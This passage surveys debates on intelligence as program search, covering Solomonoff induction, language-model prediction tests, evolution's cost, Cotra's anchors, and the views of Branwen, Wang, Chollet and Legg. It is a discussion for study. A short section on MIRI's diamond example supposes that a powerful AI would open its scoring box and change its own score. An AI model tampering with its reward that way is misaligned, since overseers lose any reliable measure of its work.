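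Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but point out that it gives only a lower limit on the sum. Other programs may account for nearly all the weight. A program of about 5,000 bits can print a million outputs of a pseudorandom function, but the record of those outputs would stay close to a million bits however long the network was trained. Wan and Mei's later version assumes the disputed point, that the model-based programs account for most of the weight.

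### Are language models only lossy compressors?

Zenil and colleagues argue that language models summarise the statistics of their training text rather than estimate which programs could have produced it. Their main reason is that log loss has no term for program length. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training data, whatever the data are. Using more computation on the same objective brings the model closer to that match but doesn't introduce a preference for short programs.

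This is correct about the loss, but Furman locates the preference in how weights map to functions. Many weight settings fit a finite set of examples about equally well, and Furman thinks this mapping determines which of them training reaches. Zenil and colleagues allow that a network could learn to approximate universal prediction. They also exempt recent systems such as Fable and Astra, which they say combine language models with explicit model building.

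Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models read sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each next digit. For comparison, they used a class of 177,591 simple programs, weighted by length, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, or KT. Like Laplace's rule, KT predicts from how often each symbol has occurred and ignores all other patterns. A mixture that gives KT a weight of one tenth never needs over log2(10) ≈ 3.32 bits more than KT to encode a sequence.

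Every model, on its worst sequence of 24 digits, trailed KT by more than the 3.32-bit limit. The smallest gap was 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 and the largest 128. But that limit depends on the weight that the experimenters gave KT. In Solomonoff's own mixture, the limit is roughly the length of the shortest program for KT, which could be far more than 3.32 bits.

A gap that keeps growing would be better evidence against the models, because the gap for Solomonoff's predictor stays below some fixed limit. Zenil and colleagues followed six models for 256 digits. Three models' gaps levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, and the other three models' gaps kept growing. This counts against the view that every language model approximates Solomonoff induction, although 256 digits can't show that a gap will grow forever.

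A separate experiment used 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250. Each method was given 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on just those 16 bits got 54% right. A vote among the listed rules that fitted those bits, with shorter programs counting more, got 65%. The vote had an advantage, because its list always contained the right rule. Counting all the fitting rules equally got 75%, so the preference for short programs didn't help here.

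Zenil and colleagues also tested whether larger models come closer to weighting programs by length. In one family of models, the larger ones seemed to come closer, while in another they were further away. When they put a space after each digit, most of the first family's trend disappeared, and one model in the second family moved from far on one side of the scale to far on the other. They concluded that the test had not established an effect of size in either direction.

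## Evolution as a search for an intelligent program

Gradient descent adjusts a network that people have designed, using a learning method they have chosen, but evolution started with neither. Genomes varied, some left more copies than others, and eventually brains that could learn evolved. Knowing how much luck this took would help us estimate how hard it is to find the program of a mind.

A blind search is very unlikely to have found an intelligent program on one planet. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each creature had been one random guess, all of life's history would have been enough to find a program of about 100 to 133 bits. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts the information in the human genome at 750 megabytes, or six billion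 bits. Much of that has nothing to do with intelligence, but even a millionth of it is 6,000 bits. So unless life on Earth was extraordinarily lucky, selection must have built up most of the program through small changes that each helped.

### The argument that designing a mind is intractable

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay by a writer known as Squark, argues for luck. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can deal with about as wide a range of problems as a person can. The argument has four steps:

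1. Designing an AGI is an optimisation problem, which is to find a program that scores high on a measure like Legg and Hutter's.
2. This problem is probably intractable. Squark conjectures that the work grows exponentially with the length of the program, and guesses that more intelligent programs have higher Kt complexity.
3. Evolution had limited resources too, so its chance of success on any one planet was tiny. In an infinite universe it still succeeds somewhere, and only on those planets is there anyone to notice.
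4. Engineers can't count on such luck, so they will have to copy the hard part from the human brain.

Most of the argument depends on the second step, which Squark supports mainly by analogy. Squark argues that an AGI would be a "magic wand", because people could give it any other problem, and that methods that are too good to be true tend to be mathematically impossible. Squark also points to Solomonoff induction with a time limit of T steps, which is computable but slower by a factor of about T × 2^T. Under some assumptions, a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly would make this kind of induction feasible. Squark accepts that brains contain no such machine. On this view, an intelligent program runs efficiently once it exists, and only the search for it is intractable.

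To fit the timing of human evolution, Squark divides intelligence into two modules. The easy one improves through ordinary selection. The hard one contains most of the complexity and appeared by luck, perhaps in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, after which selection quickly adapted the easy module to it. If so, engineers could improve the easy module but not the hard one.

### Any adequate program will do

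Several readers disputed the link between complexity and difficulty. One pointed out that random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, yet anyone can produce one by tossing coins. Squark answered that the argument concerns Kt, which also counts running time. But the first reader's stronger point was that a designer wants any program that works, not the shortest one.

If one in a million programs of 1,000 bits is intelligent enough, there are about 2^980 adequate programs, and nearly all of them have a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly 980 bits or more. Picking programs at random would still find one after about a million tries, so the complexity of a typical solution doesn't determine how hard it is to find some solution. Squark's argument requires every adequate program to have a high Kt, and Squark offers only the analogies as a reason to believe this.

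Another exchange concerned a possible trick, in which a short, fast program outputs an "AGI" whose first act is to search for a better AGI. The time spent searching would then count toward the AGI's own running time instead of Kt. Squark replied that a sensible measure of intelligence counts computing time, so such a program would score low on it. This is a fair reply, and it also shows how much the conjecture depends on the choice of measure.

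Readers also objected, much as Branwen does, that a problem can be hard in general but manageable in practice. Squark conceded that the general problem could be exponential even if human-level intelligence is achievable with practical resources. After that concession, the essay supports only its opening claim, that there is a significant probability of intractability.

Another reader considered embryos instead of evolution. A few tens of thousands of genes, with the cells around them, reliably produce a thinking brain in each generation. Even if this process began as a fluke, it is now repeatable, and people can study it. This fits Squark's advice to copy the brain, but it suggests that engineers could copy the instructions for growing a brain and let development and learning produce the adult's wiring.

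Squark also held that AI fails at creative tasks such as proving theorems, and that nobody could practically invent the heuristics behind human creativity without copying them from a brain. AI systems have since proved major theorems, and nobody reverse-engineered a brain to build them. This is strong evidence against the need to copy a brain. But these systems learned from human writing, so their success is weaker evidence about a search that starts with no human examples.

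### What our own existence can tell us

After a reader mentioned Shulman and Bostrom's paper, Squark called the essay's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified", but still expected a better analysis to support the conclusion.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one living planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. Those are the odds of guessing about 3,300 bits correctly, or some 400 typed characters. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

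What we should infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people exist. Heads results in ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails results in a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of them raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and the two are equally likely afterwards.

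The second assumption strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, because that hypothesis implies 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. No realistic evidence could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation may seem objectionable. Under the same assumption, anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. With self-sampling alone, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, and the answer has to come from the details of Earth's history.

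### Octopuses, crows and locks

Because of a selection effect, we were bound to find that our own ancestors evolved the abilities we have. The effect doesn't guarantee that other lineages evolved similar abilities, so the cases where they did are evidence that these abilities are fairly easy to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

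Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as evidence that evolving fairly clever animals from the first nervous systems was not extremely hard. But all these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and possibly some less obvious feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use a family of proteins that their common ancestor already had. Crows' brains might also use methods that don't extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks.

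In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple nervous system. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of chimpanzees, crows or octopuses and that of people. Or the wormlike ancestor may have happened to have a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species on Earth doesn't show which of these is true, because the first such species may take over the niche before another can evolve.

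The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. Robin Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In one such success, the three hardest locks took 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about as long as these in the rare successful attempts, so we can't tell from the times how difficult each hard lock was.

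The timing of intelligence on Earth limits how many hard steps evolution is likely to have needed, because many hard steps would usually use up nearly all the available time. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. If Earth will be habitable for another 1.1 billion years out of a total of 5.5 billion, intelligence appeared within the first 80% of the period. Among planets where intelligence appears at all, the share where it appears this early is 0.8^n, which is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven and only 1% for twenty. Evolution could have needed a few extremely unlikely steps, but probably not hundreds.

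Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue against the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. We have no reason to expect that intelligence typically takes about as long to evolve as a planet lasts. If it typically took much less time, we would probably have evolved earlier, so Carter inferred that it probably takes much longer.

In the terms of Silva's analysis of program search, a hard step is a group of coupled changes that help only when they occur together. The evidence allows at most about one such step since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees' six million years ago, and Squark's scenario needs only one. A reader suggested that the step came earlier, because chimpanzees already show self-awareness and solve problems. An earlier step conflicts with the evidence from octopuses and crows, unless it came before our common ancestor with them. Squark's scenario therefore remains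 possible only if the step came before that ancestor or after the split from chimpanzees.

### The price of repeating evolution

If evolution wasn't especially lucky, engineers could in principle repeat its search on computers. Ajeya Cotra estimated the cost in July 2020, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy about when "transformative" AI, with a drastic effect on the world economy, might become affordable. Cotra multiplied two numbers:

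- About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first animals with neurons.
- Animal brains carried out about 10^25 operations per second. This assumes 10^21 creatures alive at a time, each with a brain like a nematode worm's that performs 10,000 operations per second.

The product is 10^41 operations. Worms account for most of the total because so many have existed for so long. The seven billion people alive at the time of the report contributed about as much brain computation as all the worms alive then, but for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no people.

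Cotra allowed for errors of many orders of magnitude in either direction. The figure leaves out computation before neurons existed, and it counts only nervous systems, although simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their neurons. But engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests of intelligence than nature did. Cotra didn't adjust the median for these possible reductions, partly to make up for the omissions.

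Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation would also have to include the animals' environment. If simulating the environment may take no more computation than simulating the brains, only 10,000 operations per second are available for each worm's share of the soil, the water and the other creatures. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. A physically exact environment would take far too much computation to be feasible.

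Their own estimate is even less certain than Cotra's. To simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year, a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. They say that avoiding nature's inefficiencies might reduce this by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to tell which.

Actual training runs are far smaller. The research institute Epoch AI, in an overview from 2026, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run:

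| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10^24 |
| Training of Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10^26 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| The same, over a billion years (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |

By these figures, Grok 4's training took as much computation as 500 human brains perform while growing up, or as all animal brains performed in 50 seconds of evolution. Cotra made a similar comparison with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training used less computation than a second of evolution, so if engineers searched no better than evolution, it should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. These comparisons are good evidence that gradient descent uses computation far more efficiently than natural selection, at least for the skills that people have trained networks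 on.

Cotra gave the evolution figure a weight of 10% and put most of the rest on estimates based on neural networks, with medians between 10^31 and 10^38. She thought there was about a 90% chance that, with the methods of 2020, no more computation than the evolution figure would be needed.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains that Cotra assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data showed their efficiency roughly tripling each year. Over six years, the first rate cuts the computation needed by a factor of five and the second by a factor of about 700. This error helped put her central forecast in the 2050s, which is about twenty years too late according to the article.

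### Designing the learner by hand

Cotra's figures for evolution and for a single lifetime differ by a factor of 10^17 because they rest on different assumptions. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that the lifetime figure assumes intelligence comes mostly from the learning method, while the evolution figure assumes that most of the work is in finding the brain's initial structure and its learning method.

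Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that people will write the learning method themselves rather than find it by blind search. An evolutionary search has to let each candidate learn for a while before scoring it, so every trial takes a lot of computation. A person who understands what a learner needs can skip most of the trials.

Byrnes gives the example of tree search, the method chess programs use to look ahead through possible moves. If nobody had thought of it, he doubts that relying on an older kind of neural network to discover it during training would work well. The network's basic operations don't suit the task, so even if it found something equivalent, the result might be orders of magnitude slower. He expects people to invent better learning methods instead, as they have for years. An automated search over low-level computer code could avoid the mismatch, but he considers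 it infeasible.

A critic replied that machine learning already relies on automated search more than other engineering does, since the programs inside trained networks had changed enormously while the training methods had changed little. Byrnes partly agreed, but noted that people had also invented important new designs, including the transformer. The critic also noted that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could read an article and then answer questions about it, which suggests that training had already found a kind of learning method. Byrnes accepted this in a sense, but doubted that such a network could become an AGI without further training as it went along. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the unfamiliar ARC games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which makes that doubt harder to maintain.

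Even if Byrnes is right about how people will build AI, evolution may still set an upper limit on the difficulty, because engineers with enough computing power could run a search like evolution's if every cleverer method failed. But this limit holds only if Earth's history was fairly typical. If only one suitable planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, Cotra's 10^41 operations become 10^47 on average, and under Hard Intelligence the limit is useless. Even 10^41 is a very loose limit, since it is 200 trillion times the computation used for Grok 4.

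### Why general learning is rare

Human-level intelligence could be rare without being hard for evolution to find. Since genes can encode a skill directly, Branwen thinks a general ability to learn seldom helps an animal if its niche stays the same, its life is short or learning takes a lot of time or energy. An insect that lives for 20 days and spends five of them learning to find food has lost a quarter of its life, while a rival born with the skill can start at once.

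Shulman and Bostrom describe similar disadvantages. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a very deadly environment few animals live long enough to benefit from what they learn. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, so a general learner can fail to evolve even when only a few small changes would produce one.

Branwen and Squark both expect human-level intelligence to be rare, but they disagree about what would make it easier to find. If Branwen is right, engineers can do much better than evolution by scoring candidates on how well they learn. Squark's view implies that changing the score won't help much, because no series of small improvements leads to the hard module. The repeated evolution of clever animals fits Branwen's account better, since it shows that selection can improve learning in several lineages when conditions favour it, but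 it doesn't rule out a hard final step to human-level intelligence.

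## Whether the framing hides the hard part

Branwen's explanation of why general learning is rare assumes that intelligence is nothing more than a search for programs. Branwen has evidence for this, but critics argue that the word "search" hides what most needs explaining.

### Branwen's evidence

In the mid-2000s, Branwen read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that once computers were powerful enough, people would find the algorithms for human-level AI. This seemed like magical thinking to Branwen, who assumed that good algorithms required deep insight. Branwen gradually came to agree with them, and saw the language model GPT-3 as the crucial test. GPT-3 was a far larger version of GPT-2, so its results should have been unremarkable if size didn't matter, but Branwen found them astonishing.

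On this view, a more intelligent brain just has more computing power, so it can search through more programs for longer. Branwen compares brains to the graphics chips that do the arithmetic for neural networks. Engineers can train much smarter networks on a new chip than on an old one because the new chip multiplies faster, not because it contains a master algorithm that the old one lacks. The finished network gives the same answers on the old chip, but more slowly.

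Branwen also argues that engineers can usually extract a small network from a large one that does a particular task equally well. If so, the large network may be just a huge collection of small models, each suited to a tiny problem. Similarly, Branwen says the brain has no single "IQ gland" where an injury would eliminate fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Branwen concludes that this ability comes from recombining many separately learned solutions.

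Patel objected that his smart friends don't seem to have a long list of special tricks. They seem to have more "horsepower", which sounds more like a master algorithm. Branwen answered that the horsepower is computing power. A faster search would help with every kind of problem, so this explains what Patel noticed.

But the answer doesn't rule out a master algorithm. Both chips in Branwen's comparison run the same training method, so the comparison can't show how much the method matters. According to the figures in Astral Codex Ten's article, better algorithms cut the computation needed about 700-fold in six years.

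The argument from small networks has a similar gap. A general method can produce narrow programs, so finding a narrow program inside a large network doesn't show that the network contains nothing else. Suppose an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test, works out the rule and writes it as a program. François Chollet says in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was in the engineer's thinking. The absence of an IQ gland isn't decisive either, because no local injury would remove a single general learning rule that operated at every connection between neurons.

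People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. This may not favour Patel, because intelligence could look general even if it consisted of many parts. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Good runners would tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups too, yet fitness depends on many separate things, such as lung capacity. Being fit also doesn't enable someone to handle every physical task, such as surviving on the surface of Venus.

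### Working out the unlimited case first

MIRI, a research institute that studies how to make advanced AI safe, defends the study of impossibly powerful computers with a story about chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a hoax. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess has to follow from another. The machine was a hoax, but in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play and working backwards from the results.

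No computer could carry out Shannon's method in full, and it took almost another half-century for a machine, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue examined only a small part of the possible play, but its designers relied on concepts that Poe lacked, such as the tree of possible moves. MIRI concludes that someone who can't say how to write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter probably isn't ready to write one that runs on a real computer.

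AIXI has a similar role in the theory of intelligence. It shows how unlimited computing power could solve any problem that comes with a reward. According to MIRI, DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis on this theory as one of four signs that it was time to start work on artificial general intelligence.

The chess story is good evidence that an impractical method can clear up a confusion. It is weaker evidence that such a method brings us close to a practical one, because Shannon's procedure doesn't help us choose which lines of play to skip. MIRI's other examples, which include Turing's theory of computation and Kolmogorov's theory of probability, are also all successes, so they don't show how often researchers perfect an ideal that turns out to be useless.

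### A table that passes any finite test

Every computable behaviour has a program, so we may learn very little from the claim that intelligence is a search over programs, even if it is true. Aaronson (2011) illustrates the problem with an enormous lookup table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program, and the program passes if the judge can't reliably tell which it is. People usually judge each other to be conscious within seconds, so Aaronson generously assumes that 10^20 bits of conversation are enough for the judge to decide. A program would pass the test if it looked up its replies in a table that listed every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a particular person would give at each point.

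The table couldn't exist in practice, because there are about 10^301 possible messages of 1,000 bits (125 typed characters), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the table is finite, so a computer could use it in principle. Aaronson concludes that nobody can prove from computability theory alone that computers can't pass the test. A sceptic has to argue about resources, for example by claiming that any program that passes must be exponentially inefficient.

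Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim in 2011. Language models that fit on a single computer can now hold long, fluent conversations, which is strong evidence against it.

The philosopher Ned Block and others had already discussed the resources needed to pass the test while debating John Searle's claim that a program could pass without understanding anything. Searle's critics agreed that a giant table would understand nothing, but replied that no such table could fit in the universe. They said we would have to suppose that a compact, efficient program represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons to explain how it could pass. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but doesn't take a position on whether efficiency can make a program conscious. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) also points out that a table needs an enormous amount of memory to keep reasoning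 to a minimum.

A defender of program search can accept all of this. Solomonoff's prior favors short programs, so it gives the lookup table almost no weight. Levin search, which accounts for both length and running time, would reach a compact program that passes the test long before it reached the table. The objection therefore succeeds only against a version of the claim that ignores program length and running time.

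Even a compact, fast program may be hard to find. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. Squark made much the same conjecture about intelligence in general in an essay on evolution.

The word "search" also covers processes that differ enormously in difficulty. Creationists sometimes compare evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Aaronson answers that the expected number of tornadoes grows exponentially with the number of parts, while evolutionary processes often find good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. For example, suppose each part has a one-in-ten chance of landing in its place. The table compares tornadoes that must place every part at once with tornadoes that leave correctly placed parts alone:

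| Parts | All at once | Correct parts stay in place |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 billion tornadoes | About 28 |
| 20 | 10^20 tornadoes | About 35 |

Both processes are searches by trial and error, so calling evolution a search isn't enough to determine which row or column it belongs in. We also need to know whether evolution keeps partial progress.

### Programs that nobody understands

Program searches also leave the solving to a program that nobody has examined. Levin search is guaranteed to solve Sudoku puzzles as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor, but only because every other method is on its list. Its designer can build it without knowing how to solve a puzzle, as long as they know how to check a completed one. Having every method on the list also makes the guarantee fairly easy to prove. Proving that a particular hand-made solver is nearly the best possible would require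 ruling out better methods, which complexity theorists can rarely do.

Aaronson illustrates how much understanding can help with the question of whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes, with at most one pigeon in each. Given the question as a long list of logical conditions, a standard solver from 2011 will try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. A person sees at once that there are too many pigeons. A theory of intelligence ought to explain how people come to think of counting, and the fact that some program on Levin's list counts the pigeons doesn't explain this.

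A program can pass a test for the wrong reason. MIRI recounts a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors a human designer would have relied on. It passed the test but would have failed in a room without the computer. A simulation that left out radio waves wouldn't have revealed the problem.

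The best reply is that a search can explain where a program came from without explaining how the program works. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but biologists still have to study eyes to learn how they work. People can also examine a program once a search has found it, as Nanda and colleagues did with the network that learned to add. This is a good defence of program search as a theory of origins, but someone who wants to know how an intelligent program thinks will need another theory.

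### Problems without a score

A search needs a way to tell better candidates from worse ones. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang explains that to solve a problem by ordinary computation, we first have to define it as a function that gives an output for every valid input. Many problems people handle don't come in that form.

MIRI gives an example of a goal that sounds simple. Suppose we want a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to laboratories and factories, to make as much diamond as possible. If an indestructible box scored every action, an AIXI-like program could solve the problem by brute force. But if the box could be opened, the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score.

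Without the box, the computer would have to measure the diamond in its own predictions. An AIXI-like program can't do this, because it treats each hypothesis as a program and uses only the observations that program outputs. It has no way to find the carbon atoms in the world that the hypothesis describes. The measurement would also have to keep working if the computer learned that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI wrote that nobody knew how to build such a system, even with unlimited computing power.

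A defender of the search view can reply that vague goals are a difficulty for every theory of intelligence, and that a search doesn't need a written formula to score its candidates. A novelist scores drafts just by preferring one to another. But much of what we admire in the novelist is the ability to choose well, and we still have to explain where that ability comes from.

Branwen's own forecasts likewise have AIs producing the candidates and a person scoring them. Asked which part of the work would be automated last, Branwen imagined AI assistants bringing in "wonderful essays" while Branwen chose the best one and suggested how to improve it. Branwen also expected companies run entirely by AIs to lose to companies where a human at the top approves or rejects the AIs' proposals.

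Branwen could answer that good taste is also a program, which an earlier search found. That search needed a score too, but the chain of searches can end with evolution. Nobody had to define success for natural selection, because organisms that left more descendants became more common. This is a plausible origin for hunger and fear. It is less clear how selection for more descendants led to the standards by which mathematicians judge a proof or novelists judge a draft, and calling the process a search doesn't explain it.

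### Intelligence with limited means

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt without enough knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has finite memory and speed, faces new tasks at any moment, each with its own time pressure, and accepts tasks that its designers didn't foresee. Wang says people don't usually call a method intelligent if it solves a problem by considering every possibility, yet this is basically what AIXI does.

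Legg and Hutter rejected definitions of intelligence that include resource limits. In a passage that Wang quotes in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, they call adding such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They say we wouldn't consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller, and that it would be odd to deny that an extremely powerful new kind of computer was intelligent.

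Wang answers that an idealised theory is of little use if it leaves out a defining feature of its subject. He adds that a system with limited resources doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. A person with a deadline has to decide what to ignore, which AIXI never has to do.

The rat example is a good argument against deducting points for a large brain, but it doesn't show that time is irrelevant. If the rat needed a billion years to answer each question, we would hesitate to say it had human abilities. But a machine that answered every question instantly would be hard to call unintelligent, however it worked. Wang's definition fits the problems that real creatures face better than it fits such a machine.

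Wang also denies that his own system, NARS, solves problems by choosing from a given set of programs. It combines small reasoning steps as it goes, and divides its time among many tasks according to their priority. If the same task comes up twice, NARS may handle it differently the second time because its knowledge has changed. Wang concedes that anyone could record one of these runs afterwards and call it an algorithm, but says this would not help the system or its designers.

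This weakens the idea of searching down a fixed list more than the idea of program search in general. Schmidhuber's OOPS also builds its programs a piece at a time. But if a defender counts every choice of a next step as part of a program search, hardly any form of thinking could be a counterexample.

Another difficulty is that Wang judges adaptation by the attempt rather than the result. A change counts as adaptive if it makes sense given past experience, even if it makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would fit better with how we talk about animals and human experts.

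### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He starts from the fact that it is easy to give a system skill, either by supplying enough data or by programming the solution in advance. For example, a system could use a table that stores the right action for many situations in a video game and, in a new situation, pick the action for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but its ability to handle unfamiliar situations would never improve.

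Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. In 2019, Chollet thought deep networks in general were much like the table, but the later ARC results make that view hard to maintain.

Chollet's set-up describes a program search quite directly. An intelligent system goes through training on a task and produces a "skill program", which then has to handle new situations without the system's help. Roughly, the system's score on the task is

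skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The overall score is an average over many tasks, in which tasks that we value more count for more. The last three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- **Priors** are the part that the system contains before training.
- **Experience** is the part that it receives during training, counting only information that is relevant and still new to the system at the time.
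- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part that would still be missing even if someone had both the untrained system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training.

Suppose the shortest good program has 1,000 bits, and two systems each start with 400 of them. The training data contain the other 600. One system learns them the first time it sees them, so its priors and experience, as fractions of the program's length, add up to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The other has to see the same information three times before it learns any of it, so its total is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. If they end up equally skilled, the faster learner's score is 2.2 times as high.

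Chollet and Branwen find intelligence in different places. Chollet counts a search engine that writes programs for ARC puzzles as an intelligent system, and the programs as only its output. Branwen emphasises the stock of programs that have already been found. Both reject the idea of a universal intelligence. Chollet notes that people very quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points. Finding the longest route looks like a similar problem on paper, but people do worse at it than a very simple rule.

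Chollet's formula counts information but not computing time. A system that tried every program of up to 100 bits could score very well if it needed only a few examples, even if the search took billions of years. So the formula addresses the complaint that anyone can produce skill by supplying enough data, but not Wang's complaint about time.

Chollet also doubts that the shortest program for the past is the best guide to the future. Suppose −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". A short rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". If the next number is −0.1 and is labeled "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. This is a fair warning against trusting only the shortest program, but it doesn't refute Solomonoff's method, which gives some weight to every program that fits.

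Chollet doesn't present the formula as the one true definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that learning skills efficiently is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

### How complex a general predictor must be

A theorem in Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) seems to support Branwen's denial of a master algorithm. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence that has a program of up to n bits must itself contain about n bits or more. This holds even though the predictor may use unlimited time and memory, and only has to stop making mistakes eventually.

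The proof adds a count of bits to Putnam's diagonal argument. The program that prints the opposite of each prediction contains the predictor and, say, 100 bits of extra code. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits, the sequence that defeats it must need a program longer than 10,000 bits, so the predictor must be longer than 9,900 bits.

Legg shows that a predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough to learn to predict any sequence that a program of up to n bits can print. Most of the predictor's bits store the number of such programs that print forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side. Once that many of them have printed enough bits, it can safely ignore the others and follow the first program that matches the data. Without the number, it couldn't tell whether a program that had stopped printing was slow or would never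 print again. So the predictor's bits don't have to contain a large collection of special skills.

But Legg also proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can print with the nth bit appearing within 2^n steps, for all n past some point. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. The sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to compute, because any program that prints one takes more than 2^n steps to reach the nth bit for infinitely many n. At n = 100, 2^n is already over 10^30.

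The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a master algorithm for the patterns we might actually meet. Legg's short predictor is one, but it is too slow to use. After 100 bits of data, it may need about 6 × 10^60 steps to predict the next bit.

The theorem supports Branwen more strongly if the predictor has a time limit. The program that prints the opposite of each prediction takes hardly any longer per bit than the predictor. So a fast predictor that could learn every sequence generated by a similarly fast program of up to n bits would itself have to contain about n bits, which means a very short program alone can't provide fast, general prediction.

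But Legg's theorem still differs somewhat from Branwen's claim. The bits in the theorem have to be in the predictor before it sees the sequence, and Legg says that observing the sequence can't supply them, whereas Branwen's special cases are mostly things that people learn. The theorem also covers every sequence up to a certain complexity, including sequences designed to defeat the predictor, which may be rare in the world.

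Legg's last theorem limits what can be proved about predictors. Suppose a mathematician could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits. A fairly short program could then search all possible proofs, find this one and print the predictor. But the predictor must contain about a million bits, so no short program can print it, and the proof can't exist. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and universal machine, such proofs become impossible above about 1,000 bits.

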